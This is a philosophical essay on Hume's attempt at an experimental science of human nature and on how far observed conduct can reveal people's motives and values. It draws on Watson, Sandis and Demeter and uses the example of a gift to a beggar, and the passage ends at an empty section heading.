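# Can a Science of Human Nature Tell Us What People Value? Hume's Argument and the Limits of Inferring Motives from Conduct

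## What the question asks

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume proposed a science of human nature based on observing how people live. He thought it could become as certain as any other science. Such a science would have to find out, among other things, what people care about. The question is whether anyone can find that out by watching what people do, and Hume and later philosophers and economists have answered it quite differently.

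### Hume and the *Treatise*

Hume's family wanted him to be a lawyer, but he wanted to read philosophy. Qu and Radcliffe report in their encyclopedia entry, *David Hume*, that his studies brought on a nervous breakdown in 1729, that he took some years to recover, and that he moved to France in 1734 and began writing the *Treatise* there at twenty-three. The first two books, on the understanding and on the passions, came out anonymously in 1739, and the third, on morals, followed in 1740. Sales were so slow that no second edition appeared in Hume's lifetime, according to Norton and Norton (2007), who edited the modern critical text. Late in life Hume asked readers to judge him by his later, shorter books, although he had told a friend that their philosophical principles were the same as those of the *Treatise*. Scholars still disagree about how much he changed his mind.

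In a 1734 letter to a physician, which Norton and Norton quote at length, Hume complained that the moral philosophy of the ancients depended "more upon Invention than Experience". He said each philosopher had drawn up a scheme of virtue and happiness from his own imagination, without looking at what human beings are like. This complaint led him to make human nature his principal study.

Five years later, in the *Introduction* to the *Treatise*, Hume made a much larger claim for that study, which he called the "science of man". He held that all the other sciences depend on it to some degree. Even mathematics does, because people must use their own powers of judgement to tell whether a proof is good. Logic, morals, politics and criticism (the study of taste) depend on it more closely, since their subject matter is human reasoning, feeling and society. Philosophers had so far been capturing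 "a castle or village on the frontier", and Hume proposed to march straight on the capital, human nature itself. He thought the only solid foundation for the science of man was experience and observation.

The subtitle of the *Treatise* describes it as an attempt to introduce "the experimental Method of Reasoning into Moral Subjects", and two of those words have changed their meaning. "Moral" is the easier one to explain. In *Of the Different Species of Philosophy*, the opening section of a book he published in 1748, Hume uses "moral philosophy" and "the science of human nature" as names for the same subject. It covered the whole study of human beings, which included ethics but also politics, psychology and economics, the fields Qu and Radcliffe list.

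Hume distinguished two ways of working in this field. Some philosophers, whom he compared to painters, describe virtue attractively so that readers will come to love it. Others, whom he compared to anatomists, examine human nature coldly to find the principles that govern how people think and feel and what makes them approve or blame. He added that a painter does well to know some anatomy. The *Treatise* is a work of anatomy, and Demeter (2025), in *Hume’s methodological solipsism*, accordingly takes its subtitle to promise an empirical explanation of the mind, not instructions for living. On Demeter's reading, though, Hume spends much of the book comparing perceptions within the mind, so the programme of watching people live does not fully describe what he did.

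### What counted as an experiment

Hume's contemporaries knew well the kind of experiment that modern readers associate with a laboratory, in which someone changes one thing and watches what happens to another. *Early Modern Experimental Philosophy* (Anstey and Vanzo, 2016) describes how the chemist Robert Boyle put a column of mercury inside a glass vessel and pumped out the air. The mercury fell, then rose again when he let the air back in.

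But the word "experiment" also covered much that involved no apparatus or intervention. Norton and Norton point out that writers of the period drew no sharp line between "experience" and "experiment". The experiments of Francis Bacon, whom Hume regarded as the founder of the new method, were typically written records of common experiences. Anstey and Vanzo find that the philosophers who applied the method to morals used "experiment" and "observation" almost as synonyms. Some of these philosophers relied almost entirely on introspection. The Scottish philosopher George Turnbull invited each reader to reflect on whether he naturally approved of certain actions and disapproved of others, and counted the result as experimental evidence. To Anstey and Vanzo, this looks suspiciously like the armchair speculation that the experimental philosophers had set out to replace.

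Hume recommended a more outward-looking method, drawing his experiments from people's behaviour in company, in business and in their pleasures. The philosopher's work was to collect such cases and compare them. Observing people at a card game could count as an experiment in this sense.

### A gift to a beggar

Such an observer might see a man give ten pounds to a beggar while a colleague watches. The man may have pitied the beggar. He may have wanted his colleague to think well of him, and would have walked past if he had been alone. He may have felt guilty about his own comfortable life and given the money to ease the guilt. Or he may have mistaken the beggar for someone he had served with in the army, and given out of loyalty. His conduct would look the same to the observer in each case.

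A *motive* is the desire or passion that actually produced an act. The man may have foreseen his colleague's approval, and even enjoyed it, without being moved by it. His mistake about the army is not a motive either, at least as Hume understood motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* explains his view that passions, which for him included desires and appetites as well as emotions, produce intentional acts, while reason supplies information about the facts and about the means to what we already want. So the man already has the loyalty, and the false belief leads him to direct it at the wrong person. If the belief were corrected, he would no longer wish to give, though he would be as loyal as before. An observer who didn't know about the mistake would credit him with a concern for beggars that he doesn't have.

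The puzzle is older than Hume. The seventeenth-century biographer John Aubrey tells how his friend, the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, gave sixpence to a poor and infirm old man in the Strand, in London. A clergyman asked Hobbes whether he would have done it if Christ had not commanded it. Hobbes said yes, because it had pained him to think of the old man's condition, and the alms that gave the man some relief "doth also ease me".

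That answer is consistent with two motives. Perhaps Hobbes wanted the old man to be better off, and his own ease was a side effect. In that case the old man's relief was an *ultimate end*, something a person wants for its own sake. Or perhaps Hobbes gave to stop his own pain, and the old man's relief was only a means. Crossing the road would then have served him equally well if it had also stopped the pain. Philosophers before Hume had argued at length over whether people are fundamentally selfish or benevolent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume thought they are both, and kinder to their friends than to strangers.

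A *preference* is a ranking of options. Some writers take the ranking to be a state of mind that a person's choices express more or less faithfully, and others mean by it only a pattern in the choices themselves. The philosopher Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, describes how decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, turns such a ranking into a rule for acting. Each possible outcome *o* gets a number *v(o)* according to its place in the ranking. The desirability of an act *a* is then the sum, over all the outcomes, of each outcome's number multiplied by the probability that the act will lead to it:

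D(a) = Σ P(o | a) × v(o)

The rational agent performs the act with the highest total. Suppose the man values a meal for the beggar at 10, keeping his ten pounds at 4, and seeing the money wasted at 0. If he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the gift will buy a meal, giving scores 6 and he gives. If he thinks the chance is 30 per cent, giving scores 3 and he keeps his money, although he values the outcomes just as before. Giving also scores 6 for another man who cares nothing for the beggar's meal but values his colleague's good opinion at 6 and is sure of getting it.

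### Wanting and valuing

Watson argues that "what the man wants" and "what the man values" do not mean the same thing. He was writing about freedom, and in particular about people such as kleptomaniacs, who act intentionally but don't seem to control what they do. To make sense of them, he had to allow that someone can want a thing without valuing it.

In one of Watson's examples, a mother has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath. In another, a squash player who is losing humiliatingly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Watson says it would be a mistake to suppose that the mother sees some small good in drowning the child that other considerations outweigh. She places no positive value on it, but she feels the urge anyway.

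These urges pass quickly, but Watson sees no reason why a lasting desire could not be like them. He contrasts two men who both have sexual desires. One has decided that a celibate life will be the most fulfilling for him, and he counts what he gives up as a real loss, if perhaps a small one. The other believes that his desires are the work of the devil, so he sees no reason to act on them and thinks he loses nothing if he abstains. An observer who knew only that both men abstained could not tell which of them saw it as a loss. Watson grants that it is probably rare for a person to see no value at all in what he wants. A person can also value a thing to some extent but want it more strongly than he values it, and so pursue it at the expense of something he thinks better.

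Valuing also differs from having a conscience. Someone brought up to think divorce wicked may still feel an aversion to it after they stop seeing any justification for staying married. On Watson's account, that aversion is as independent of the person's judgement as hunger is. Likewise, a man whose parents taught him never to refuse a beggar might feel a pang of guilt and hand over the ten pounds, even though he has believed for years that such gifts do more harm than good.

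Watson suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends that he would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving himself, as making up a good and defensible life. He admits that it is something of a fiction to credit most people with such a worked-out plan. He also admits that wanting and valuing are hard to tell apart in behaviour, since valuing a thing partly means being disposed to try to get it. The difference lies in where a want comes from, and one want can have several sources. A person may want to eat because he is hungry, because he enjoys it, or because he wants to stay well nourished. Still, if a person never felt the slightest inclination to act on a value he professed, that would be evidence that he didn't hold it. Asking him what he values isn't fully reliable either, because a strong desire can colour his judgement while it lasts, so that he sincerely calls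 a thing good in the evening and regrets having said so in the morning.

Watson presents this view as closer to Plato's than to Hume's, because it treats judgements about what is good as a source of motivation in their own right. A follower of Hume can accept the story of the mother but describe it differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume held that when we resist a bad impulse, the resistance comes from another passion, often one so calm that we mistake it for reason.

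The values in Watson's account may also lack the authority he gives them. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that a desire is truly a person's own when the person wants to be moved by it. Watson objected that this further want is just another desire, so the same question arises about it, and so on without end. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* argues that Watson faces the same regress about values unless he can give persuasive reasons for holding the ones he calls rational. This objection has force against a theory of what makes an action free, but less against the observation that people sometimes want what they would not defend. A modest definition can capture that observation: to *value* something is to care about it in a way that one stands by on reflection.

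### Three questions

Suppose we knew that the man with the ten pounds gave out of pity, and that on a calm day he would stand by that motive and say that relieving distress is one of the things that matter most to him. We would then know something about what he values. The question is whether we can learn this sort of thing from conduct.

We might know that a man values the relief of distress and still have no idea why. We could explain his pity by a general tendency to share the feelings of others, but we would then have to say where that tendency comes from. Can we ultimately explain why people value what they do? Hume thought not, because explanations end at principles for which we can give no reason beyond our experience that they hold.

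We would still not know whether the man is right. A critic might say that gifts to beggars keep people on the street, or that pity is a poor guide to helping anybody. The fact that the man values relieving distress doesn't answer the critic, and it wouldn't even if everyone else in the country valued it too, unless some further argument led from "is" to "ought". So does discovering what people value show what is worth valuing?

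Each step from one of these questions to the next needs its own argument, which is easy to overlook. Someone might notice that people buy a lot of lottery tickets, conclude that they value gambling, decide that this is human nature, and recommend more lotteries, without defending any of these inferences.

Hume holds that careful observation of ordinary life can reveal people's motives, but never the ultimate principles behind them. Some economists have argued that choices can show only whether a person chooses consistently. Some philosophers have held that conduct shows what people value, but only to an observer who already assumes that they are mostly rational.

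## Hume's argument that ultimate principles lie beyond experience

In the last three paragraphs of the *Treatise*'s Introduction, Hume explains why he thinks ultimate principles are out of reach. An *ultimate principle* is a feature of the mind that explains others but that we cannot explain further. Hume thinks that a philosopher who had found a very general principle could not justifiably claim to have explained why it holds, or to have shown that no deeper principle explains it.

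### From unknown essences to unexplained principles

Hume begins by claiming that the essence of the mind is as unknown to us as the essence of bodies. In the philosophy of his time, the *essence* of a thing was the inner nature from which its powers follow. If we knew the essence of gunpowder, we could work out, without ever lighting any, that it explodes. Slavov's *Newton and Hume* lists the explosion of gunpowder among Hume's examples of things nobody could know before experience, along with flame causing heat and a lodestone attracting metal. Hume thinks we are no better placed with the mind, so someone who had never met any people could not work out that flattery pleases them.

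Demeter collects the passages in which Hume resists the objection that we know our own minds from the inside, as we never know gunpowder. Some mental processes, such as the influence of habit, don't feel like anything, and we easily mistake a calm passion for reason. We know how a passion feels while we have it, but we can't tell from the feeling what the passion consists of or what it will cause.

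So we have to learn the mind's powers as we learn those of gunpowder, by seeing what happens in different circumstances. Hume adds that we should make our principles as general as we can, "explaining all effects from the simplest and fewest causes". An observer might notice that people wince when a stranger gets hurt, and that they enjoy thinking about the comforts of a rich man's house they will never enter. It would be better to explain both by a single tendency to share other people's feelings.

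However far the observer takes this, Hume says, "we cannot go beyond experience", and we should reject any hypothesis that "pretends" (claims) to discover the "ultimate original qualities of human nature". He doesn't explain how the second point follows from the first, but the missing step is easy to supply. We accept each principle because we have seen that it holds. To explain it we would need a more general principle, which we would accept on the same grounds. Our most general principles at any time therefore rest only on experience. We can't tell from that experience that nothing more general lies behind them, so we can't claim that they are ultimate.

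Hume says that we ought to reject such hypotheses "at first". A modern reader may take this to mean "for the time being", which would leave room for a change of mind. It more probably means "at the outset", since in the next paragraph Hume speaks of something that "required no study at first". On either reading he concedes something, because his rule puts the burden of proof on the people who make such claims but does not show that human nature has no ultimate qualities. The concession is small, since in the next two paragraphs he calls it an "impossibility" to explain ultimate principles and does not suggest that later evidence could change this.

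Hume expected some readers to find this limit disappointing, and he offered them an odd consolation: "despair has almost the same effect upon us with enjoyment". He says that a desire disappears once we see that we cannot satisfy it. This is itself a doubtful claim about human nature, since a widow can know that her husband will not come back and still want him back. Hume's own desires did not always disappear in this way. Boehm points out in *Experimental Philosophy, Blind Submission, and Hume’s Other Sceptical Principles* that Hume falls into despair over the weakness of his faculties at the end of the first book of the *Treatise*, although the mood soon passes. The argument doesn't depend on the consolation, because the limit may be real whether or not we are content with it.

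Hume's better defence is that every science and every craft has the same limit. A dyer may know that a certain salt fixes the colour in wool, and may even know why, but if we keep asking why, he will eventually have to say that it just does. Even Newton, who explained the fall of bodies and the motions of the planets by gravity, did not know what caused gravity. Demeter and Eric Schliesser, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Newtonianism and Anti-Newtonianism* (2007), quote Hume's later verdict that Newton had returned nature's ultimate secrets to an obscurity in which they "ever did and ever will remain". Newton, however, treated the cause of gravity as a question for further research.

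Boehm denies that the limit is a defect, arguing that Hume chose to build his science on experience, so nobody can fault it for stopping where experience stops. Boehm remarks that dogs aren't defective for being unable to fly. This answers critics who say Hume failed at what he attempted, but it is less effective against those who think he should have attempted more. It is also hard to reconcile with Hume's own word "impossibility", because if we merely chose the limit, we could choose to cross it.

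### The philosopher who experiments on himself

Hume says moral philosophy also has a "peculiar disadvantage" because it cannot set up its experiments on purpose. Someone who wants to know how one body affects another can put them together and watch. But if Hume placed himself in the situation he wanted to understand, he says, his "reflection and premeditation" would disturb the operation of his "natural principles", and he could draw no sound conclusion from what he then did or felt.

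Suppose that Hume wonders whether people give to beggars out of pity or to win approval. He goes for a walk with a colleague to look for a beggar, so that he can notice what moves him. By the time he finds one, he has been thinking about pity and approval all morning. He may give because he wants a clear result, or hold back because he would rather not discover that he is vain. Either way, he is no longer acting as he would have if he had met a beggar by chance.

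In this example the experimenter's own reflection spoils the experiment. Hume concludes much more broadly that moral philosophy cannot make its experiments "purposely", but the reason he gives covers only experiments on oneself. He could have sent an actor dressed as a beggar to meet a stranger, once when the stranger was alone and once when he was with a colleague. The stranger would have had no reason to premeditate his response. Hume doesn't discuss such a case. He might have found it dishonest, and he might have added that nobody can make a man a prince to see how he would feel. Those are fair objections to particular experiments, but they are not the argument he gave. If people know that someone is studying them, they may start to reflect as the philosopher does, and we need evidence of how much this changes their conduct.

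Demeter takes the passage as a wider warning against introspection, because we interfere with our own state of mind by examining it. On this reading, Hume would have to infer the workings of the mind from other people's behaviour. Demeter finds the same warning in the opening section of the *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Vasilyev, in *Hume's Methodology and the Science of Human Nature*, cites the same paragraph for nearly the opposite purpose. Hume writes there that we must grasp the objects of the mind in an instant, "by a superior penetration" that comes from nature and improves with practice. Vasilyev thinks this is Hume's reply to his own earlier doubts about introspection. Both may be right, since Hume could warn that the mind is hard to observe and then advise us how to observe it. But readers who lack this penetration cannot easily check the reports of a philosopher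 who claims to have it.

Hume hopes for a science of man that will "not be inferior in certainty" to any other. This promise is more modest than it sounds, because the other human sciences also depend on experience and end in principles that they can't explain. Other scientists can still stage experiments, but Hume thinks that his collection of cases from ordinary life can make up for this. Astronomers can't move the planets either, and they predict eclipses very well. A philosopher who can't arrange for the same man to meet a beggar with and without his colleague can look for men who have met beggars alone and others who have met them with a colleague. Schliesser and Demeter reproduce the rules for judging causes that Hume gives later in the *Treatise*, including the relevant rule that when two similar things have different effects, the difference in effects must come from the particular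 in which the things differ.

An observer who takes cases as he finds them cannot ensure that they differ in only one particular. Men who are alone when they meet a beggar may be poorer, or in more of a hurry, than men walking with colleagues. Elsewhere in the *Treatise* Hume is much less hopeful. In a note that Schliesser and Demeter quote, he says that when several causes could account for the same thing, "There seldom is any very precise argument to fix our choice", and we have to go by a kind of taste. A gift with four possible motives is such a case. Boehm also notes that Hume ends the first book by withdrawing every expression of absolute assurance from his writings. It seems best to read the certainty he promised as the ordinary confidence that people place in a well-tested science, and to doubt whether he had shown that the study of motives could justify even that much confidence.

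### Where a man's reasons stop

In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argues that people's reasons for acting also come to an end. A man asked why he exercises will say that he wants to keep his health. Asked why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he can give no reason. He might instead say that he needs his health for his work, that he works for money, and that money buys pleasure, but it would be absurd to ask why he wants pleasure. Hume concludes that we cannot go on for ever wanting each thing for the sake of another, and that "something must be desirable on its own account", which he calls an ultimate end.

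Hume's argument does not rule out a chain of reasons that runs in a circle, as when a man wants money to stay healthy and health to earn money. Hume ignores this possibility, perhaps because a man who wanted nothing else would have no reason to want either. The argument also does not show that everyone's reasons stop in the same place. In the next paragraph, Hume also counts virtue as an end, desirable "without fee and reward".

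A person's ultimate end is one he has no further reason for wanting, while an ultimate principle is one we cannot explain by anything further about how minds work. The man who exercises has no reason for hating pain, but a biologist can explain why he hates it, since animals that didn't mind injury would tend to die young. He could not offer this explanation as his reason, because he hated pain just as much before he heard it. An ultimate principle also need not be something anyone wants. Hume thought that the mind passes easily from one idea to another that resembles it, a tendency nobody wants for its own sake or for the sake of anything else. He declined to look for its cause because a true philosopher, in words that Boehm quotes, should "restrain the intemperate desire of searching into causes".

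We can therefore hope to discover people's ultimate ends even if ultimate principles are beyond us. To find out whether the man in the street wanted the beggar fed for the beggar's own sake, we need to know where his reasons stop, not why human beings feel pity. But Hume finds out where a man's reasons for exercising stop by asking him questions. He could not have found out by watching the man exercise, because someone who exercises to avoid pain may take the same walk every morning as someone who exercises to go on earning money.

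### A stone, a journey and a virtue

Hume's own experiments are hard to reconcile with what he says in the Introduction. He describes eight of them in *Experiments to confirm this system*, a section of the *Treatise*'s second book, and in most he imagines himself in a situation. They concern pride and humility (by which he means something close to shame), which are about oneself, and love and hatred, which are about another person. Pride and love are pleasant, and the other two are unpleasant.

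| | About oneself | About another person |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | Pride | Love |
| Unpleasant | Humility | Hatred |

Hume's hypothesis is that a thing produces one of these passions only if it is related to the passion in two ways. It must be connected with the person the passion is about, and it must itself give a pleasant or unpleasant feeling that matches the passion. A fine house is pleasant to look at, so it should make its owner proud and make other people love or esteem him.

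To test this, Hume supposes that he is with someone he neither likes nor dislikes, and that they are looking at an ordinary stone that belongs to neither of them. None of the four passions arises. They still don't arise when he supposes that the stone belongs to one of them. He then removes the ownership and adds pleasure, supposing that they are travelling through a country where both are strangers, with beautiful views, good roads and comfortable inns. He says this may put him in a good humour with himself and his companion, but it won't become settled pride or love unless he can base it on something more closely connected to one of them.

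Next Hume supplies both relations and varies them one at a time. When he supposes that he has some virtue, he feels pride. When he supposes that the virtue is his companion's, the pride turns to love. If the companion has a vice instead, the love turns to hatred, and if the vice is his own, the hatred turns to humility. When he changes the vice back into a virtue, he feels pride again. He reports the same sequence of passions for beauty and deformity, and for riches and poverty.

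One result goes against Hume's hypothesis. A brother's virtue makes us love him, and then makes us proud because he is our brother. By the same reasoning, our own virtue should make us proud and then make us love our brother, but it doesn't. Hume rescues the hypothesis by adding that the imagination passes easily from other people to ourselves, because we are always conscious of ourselves, and only with difficulty in the other direction. He then has to admit an exception, because when someone praises us, our pride readily turns into affection for him. Hume calls this exception "rather a confirmation of the rule", since the person who praised us caused our pride and we can't help thinking of him.

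Schliesser and Demeter see this way of working as a virtue, since Newton also improved his theories by studying the exceptions to them. But Newton's corrections led to further measurements that might have contradicted him. Hume adds a principle whenever he needs to explain something he and his readers already knew. With enough such principles, he could have explained the opposite results equally well.

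Hume also seems to be doing what he had said could not be done, since he deliberately places himself in the situation he is considering and notes what he feels. Schliesser and Demeter remove much of the conflict by describing these experiments as closer to systematic observations. Hume did not, for example, acquire a vice to observe its effects. Much of the time he is reminding his readers of things they have often seen, such as the vanity of people with distinguished relations, and arranging them to show the pattern.

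The circuit of virtue and vice is harder to defend in this way. When Hume transfers the virtue to his companion, he writes, "I immediately perceive the affections to wheel about". If he really felt one passion replace another, he was observing feelings he had called up by premeditation, which by his own account he should have distrusted. If he only judged what he would feel, he may have taken the answer from his theory. Demeter proposes accepting the evidence of introspection only where experimental reasoning supports it. Under this rule, Hume could use the circuit to illustrate a theory he had already established from people's conduct. But he presents these experiments as proof of the theory, and the rule would not allow the circuit to count as proof.

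### How far the method was Newton's

Scholars have long disagreed about how much of this method Hume took from Newton. Slavov distinguishes a traditional camp, which holds that Hume imitated Newton's reliance on experiment and refusal to speculate, from critics who find the likeness misleading. Boehm, whom Slavov quotes, argues that Hume meant his science to be the foundation of all the others, including Newton's, rather than to stand alongside Newton's.

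Newton's experiments were very different from Hume's. In one that Slavov describes, Newton tested nine materials in a pendulum and found that it took the same time to swing with each, within a tiny margin of error. This let him conclude that gravity accelerates them all equally. Hume measured nothing, and Schliesser and Demeter think it unlikely that he had studied the most technical parts of the *Principia*, Newton's mathematical work on motion and gravity.

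Schliesser and Demeter consider Hume's method experimental because he compared his observations, traced their similarities to common causes, and used those causes to explain other cases. In *Enlarging the Bounds of Moral Philosophy*, Demeter (2014) finds the model for this method in Newton's book on light, the *Opticks*, where Newton remarked that his method would enlarge the bounds of moral philosophy. Newton used a prism to separate white light into colours that differ in kind. On this reading, Hume similarly tried to separate human conduct into principles that differ in kind, and his science resembles the chemistry of his day more than its mechanics.

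Graciela de Pierris thinks that Hume followed the *Principia*, a view that Schliesser and Demeter report and reject. She gives special weight to Newton's rule that we may ascribe to all bodies the qualities we find in every body we can experiment on. Schliesser and Yoram Hazony reply that Hume warned against extending a pattern too far beyond the cases in which we have found it. For example, more warmth is more pleasant only up to a point, after which it hurts. The comparison with the *Opticks* fits what Hume did better than de Pierris's view does, if only because Hume hardly ever calculates.

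The dispute affects how much Hume's science can tell us about what people value. If the principles of human nature differ in kind and nobody can measure what each contributes, we may learn that a man acted from both pity and vanity without learning how much each moved him. Hume did think, however, that the strength of a desire could be partly observed. In a passage that Demeter discusses, he says that a man who desires a thousand pounds really has a thousand or more desires, which seem to him like one. No one could feel the difference that a single pound makes, but it appears in the man's preference for the larger of two sums. An observer could learn from such choices that the man wants one sum more than another, but would still have no unit for comparing his pity with his vanity.

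### Causes that nobody has seen

Successful sciences have often proposed causes that nobody had yet observed. Chemists reasoned about atoms for about a century before anyone could detect a single one. Hume's maxim that "we cannot go beyond experience" would have held these sciences back if it forbade belief in anything unobserved. It would also have ended the science of man, since nobody has ever observed another person's pity. Demeter points out that even the simple impressions from which Hume builds up all experience are theoretical entities, because everything we ordinarily experience is already complex.

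So Hume must have meant something weaker, but his readers disagree about how much weaker. Schliesser and Demeter think that for Hume, science "remains at the surface". On their reading, words like "gravity" and "elasticity" are useful names for patterns in what we observe, and scientists who use them have not discovered the powers behind those patterns. They also mention David Landy's more generous reading, on which Hume allows causes that we can represent by analogy with things we have observed. Galen Strawson goes further still and, according to Slavov, reads Hume as believing that hidden powers really exist and produce what we see, although we can't describe them.

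A motive such as pity easily passes the test of analogy, because we have all felt it and know what we are attributing to the man who gives ten pounds to a beggar. Atoms pass too, if we think of them as very small bodies. A force that acts across empty space does not, so Hume's caution would have counted against Newton, who was largely right when he extended the law of gravity to the tides, the comets and the shape of the earth. Hume knew this objection. In a speech from his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* that Schliesser and Demeter quote, the character Cleanthes says that it would be ridiculous to reject Newton's explanation of the rainbow as "too refined for human comprehension".

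Hume can answer much of this if he distinguishes deeper causes from ultimate ones. Newton explained both the fall of an apple and the orbit of the moon by a deeper cause, gravity, without claiming to know why gravity exists. Hume recommends this kind of explanation in the Introduction when he tells us to look for the fewest causes, but he forbids us to claim that we have found the ultimate ones.

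Hume himself came close to making such an announcement in the first *Enquiry*, where he listed elasticity, gravity, the cohesion of bodies and the communication of motion by impulse as "probably the ultimate causes and principles which we shall ever discover", a passage that Schliesser and Demeter also quote. Physicists have since explained elasticity and cohesion by the forces between atoms, and Einstein explained gravity by the curvature of space and time. Hume guessed wrong about where explanation would stop, and Newton was wiser to leave the question open. But Hume was right in the sense that physicists accept Einstein's equations because the equations fit what they observe, and have no deeper reason for them that everyone accepts.

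The same goes for the mind. Neuroscientists or biologists may explain why people share one another's feelings, but whatever they appeal to will itself have no explanation, at least for a while. A historian who wants to know whether a soldier acted from loyalty does not need that further explanation. The question is hard because fear of disgrace might have made the soldier do the same thing. Loyalty and fear are both familiar from experience, so the maxim that we cannot go beyond experience does not help the historian choose between them.

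## How Hume reads motives from conduct, and whether people are alike enough

Hume thought that a historian could find out about a dead soldier's loyalty, and an observer in the street about a living man's pity, even though neither can see the motive itself. In *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?*, a section in the third book of the *Treatise*, he says that when we praise an act we are praising the motive behind it. Because we can't look inside the person, we focus on his acts "as on external signs". Hume points out that if we blame a man for not helping his friend, and then learn that he badly wanted to help but something prevented him, we take the blame back.

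Hume knew that actions can be misleading signs of motives. He describes a person who feels no gratitude, dislikes himself for it, and does what a grateful person would do. This person may hope to acquire the feeling by practice, or may want to hide from himself that he lacks it. Hume adds that nobody could do this unless gratitude were a real motive in other people, since there would be nothing to imitate. That is a fair point about people in general, but it doesn't help an observer tell whether a particular person is grateful or only acting as if he were.

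### Why an act is evidence of a motive

Hume trusts the signs because of his account of causes, which he applies to human conduct in *Of the Passions*, the second book of the *Treatise*. We call fire the cause of warmth because we have seen the two together many times, and our minds have come to pass from one to the other. Hume means nothing more by a necessary connection than this regular union and the inference we draw from it. So if motives and acts regularly go together, and we regularly infer one from the other, then motives cause acts in the same sense that fire causes warmth. We don't need to see how a motive produces an act to call it a cause, because we can't see how fire produces warmth either.

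Hume thinks that everybody relies on such inferences, whatever they say about free will. A general counts on his troops to show a certain degree of courage. A prisoner with no money to offer finds his gaoler as much of an obstacle as the walls, and chooses to work on the walls. In *Of Liberty and Necessity*, a section of the first *Enquiry*, Hume adds that a man who leaves a purse full of gold on the pavement at Charing Cross at noon can no more expect to find it there an hour later than expect it to fly away.

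But people are also fickle. Hume replies that we should treat an irregular act as we treat an irregular event in nature. When past cases conflict, we subtract the smaller number from the larger and believe in proportion to what is left. Suppose the man with the ten pounds has met beggars twenty times when nobody he knew was near, and has given sixteen times. We subtract the four refusals from the sixteen gifts, and our confidence that he will give next time is proportional to the remaining twelve. Hume also thinks we should look for the causes of irregular acts rather than attribute them to chance. A peasant whose clock has stopped can say only that it often goes wrong, but a clockmaker looks for a cause, such as a grain of dust. Similarly, an obliging man may give a peevish answer because he has toothache or has missed his dinner.

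This is sound advice for an investigator. But Hume also claims that close scrutiny always reveals a contrary cause, and he has much better evidence of this for clocks than for people. He concedes that sometimes even the person who acted cannot explain what he did. An observer convinced of a man's compassion might also blame every refusal on a hidden toothache, and then nothing the man did could count against his compassion. To avoid this, the observer has to find out whether the man had toothache.

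### Choosing between motives that fit

People who pity beggars tend to give to them, but so do people who want to be admired, if someone is watching. We therefore can't tell from these general tendencies why a particular man gave. Sandis (2019), in *The Soft Science*, a chapter on Hume's philosophy of action, finds a practical method in Hume for such cases. We should ask which motive would be in character for the person, judging his character by what he has regularly done. Hume gives the example of a man who relieves the distressed, comforts the afflicted, and is generous even to complete strangers. We regard these acts as proofs of his humanity, though any one of them might have had another motive.

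The observer in the street should therefore find out how the man usually behaves. If he gives just as often when he is alone, and never mentions it afterwards, he probably didn't do it for his colleague's good opinion. If he gives only to people he takes for old soldiers, loyalty becomes more likely. Pity and guilt are harder to separate, because either could make him give when he is alone. The observer would have to look at the rest of the man's life, and might ask whether the man is also kind to people whose troubles don't make him feel guilty about his money, such as a rich friend whose wife has died.

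Sandis contrasts this method with the view of the twentieth-century philosopher Donald Davidson, for whom the reason a person acted on is the one that caused the act. Sandis thinks Davidson's test also has serious problems, but the comparison brings out a weakness in Hume's. A compassionate man may for once give out of vanity, because a colleague happens to be there. If we judge by his character, we will wrongly conclude that he gave out of pity. A follower of Hume might reply that calling pity the cause only means that the gift fits a regular pattern. But the man may regularly help people in distress and regularly show off to his colleagues, in which case the gift fits both patterns. We can judge from his character which motive is more likely, but we can't be sure why he made this particular gift.

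### How can we observe a union if we see only half of it?

Hume's argument assumes that we have observed motives and acts together. With gunpowder we see both the spark and the explosion, but with the beggar we see only the gift and have to infer the pity. If we infer it from the gift, we are merely calling whatever leads to giving "pity", and haven't observed that pity leads to giving. Hume seems to invite this objection when he writes that we "mount up" to people's motives from their actions, expressions and gestures, and then "descend" to interpret their actions from their motives.

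It is not circular to infer a motive from some acts and use it to predict others. An observer might see a man's face fall at the sight of a beggar, conclude that he is prone to pity, and predict that he will stop for an injured dog. This prediction could fail, so the observer has claimed more about the man than he has already seen. Even if it succeeds, the man may have some other feeling that has had the same effects so far. To rule that out, we would need to know about pity in some way that doesn't depend on watching what people do.

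We know some motives from our own case. Hume says that we can't define a passion in words but that everyone can form a just idea of the common ones from himself. He adds that we might be unable to explain why dogs hunt more eagerly in a pack if we had not experienced something similar. Anyone who has felt pity and then reached for his wallet has observed both the motive and the act. This is the best reply to the objection, but it gives each of us only one person to study. On Hume's own account, we don't always observe that person well, since we can mistake a calm passion for reason and hide our ingratitude from ourselves. What we learn about ourselves also applies to other people only if they are like us.

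Other people can also tell us what moved them, which gives us many more cases. But Hume holds that we have to read people's motives before we can trust what they tell us. For example, we trust the many writers who report that Caesar was killed, because they had nothing to gain and ridicule to fear, and so would not have conspired to deceive us. So our knowledge of motives can't begin with testimony, though testimony can extend it. We can check a man's word on matters anyone can see, and if he proves honest, we can take his word about his feelings. This is least reliable when we most need it, as when a man gave to impress his colleague but has a reason to say he gave out of pity, and may even believe it.

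Hume also thought that feelings pass from one creature to another, a process he called sympathy. The howling of one dog distresses other dogs, and fear can spread among animals that don't know what started it. Between people, as Hume describes it, sympathy usually begins with a face or a tone of voice, from which we form an idea of the other person's feeling. The idea then becomes so lively that we feel the same thing. So we interpret the signs before we share the feeling, and if we misread them, we will feel something the other person doesn't. An observer who feels a pang as the money changes hands may also have caught it from the beggar rather than the giver.

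Sandis suggests that, for Hume, we sometimes observe a person's reasons directly in the behaviour that expresses them, and have to infer them only in less straightforward cases. We can see that a crying child is unhappy, for example. But pity and guilt don't have such distinctive expressions, and adults can fake theirs. Someone observing the gift still has to start with the few motives he knows from his own experience and attribute them to the giver. He is justified in doing that only if people are much alike.

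### The same motives in every age

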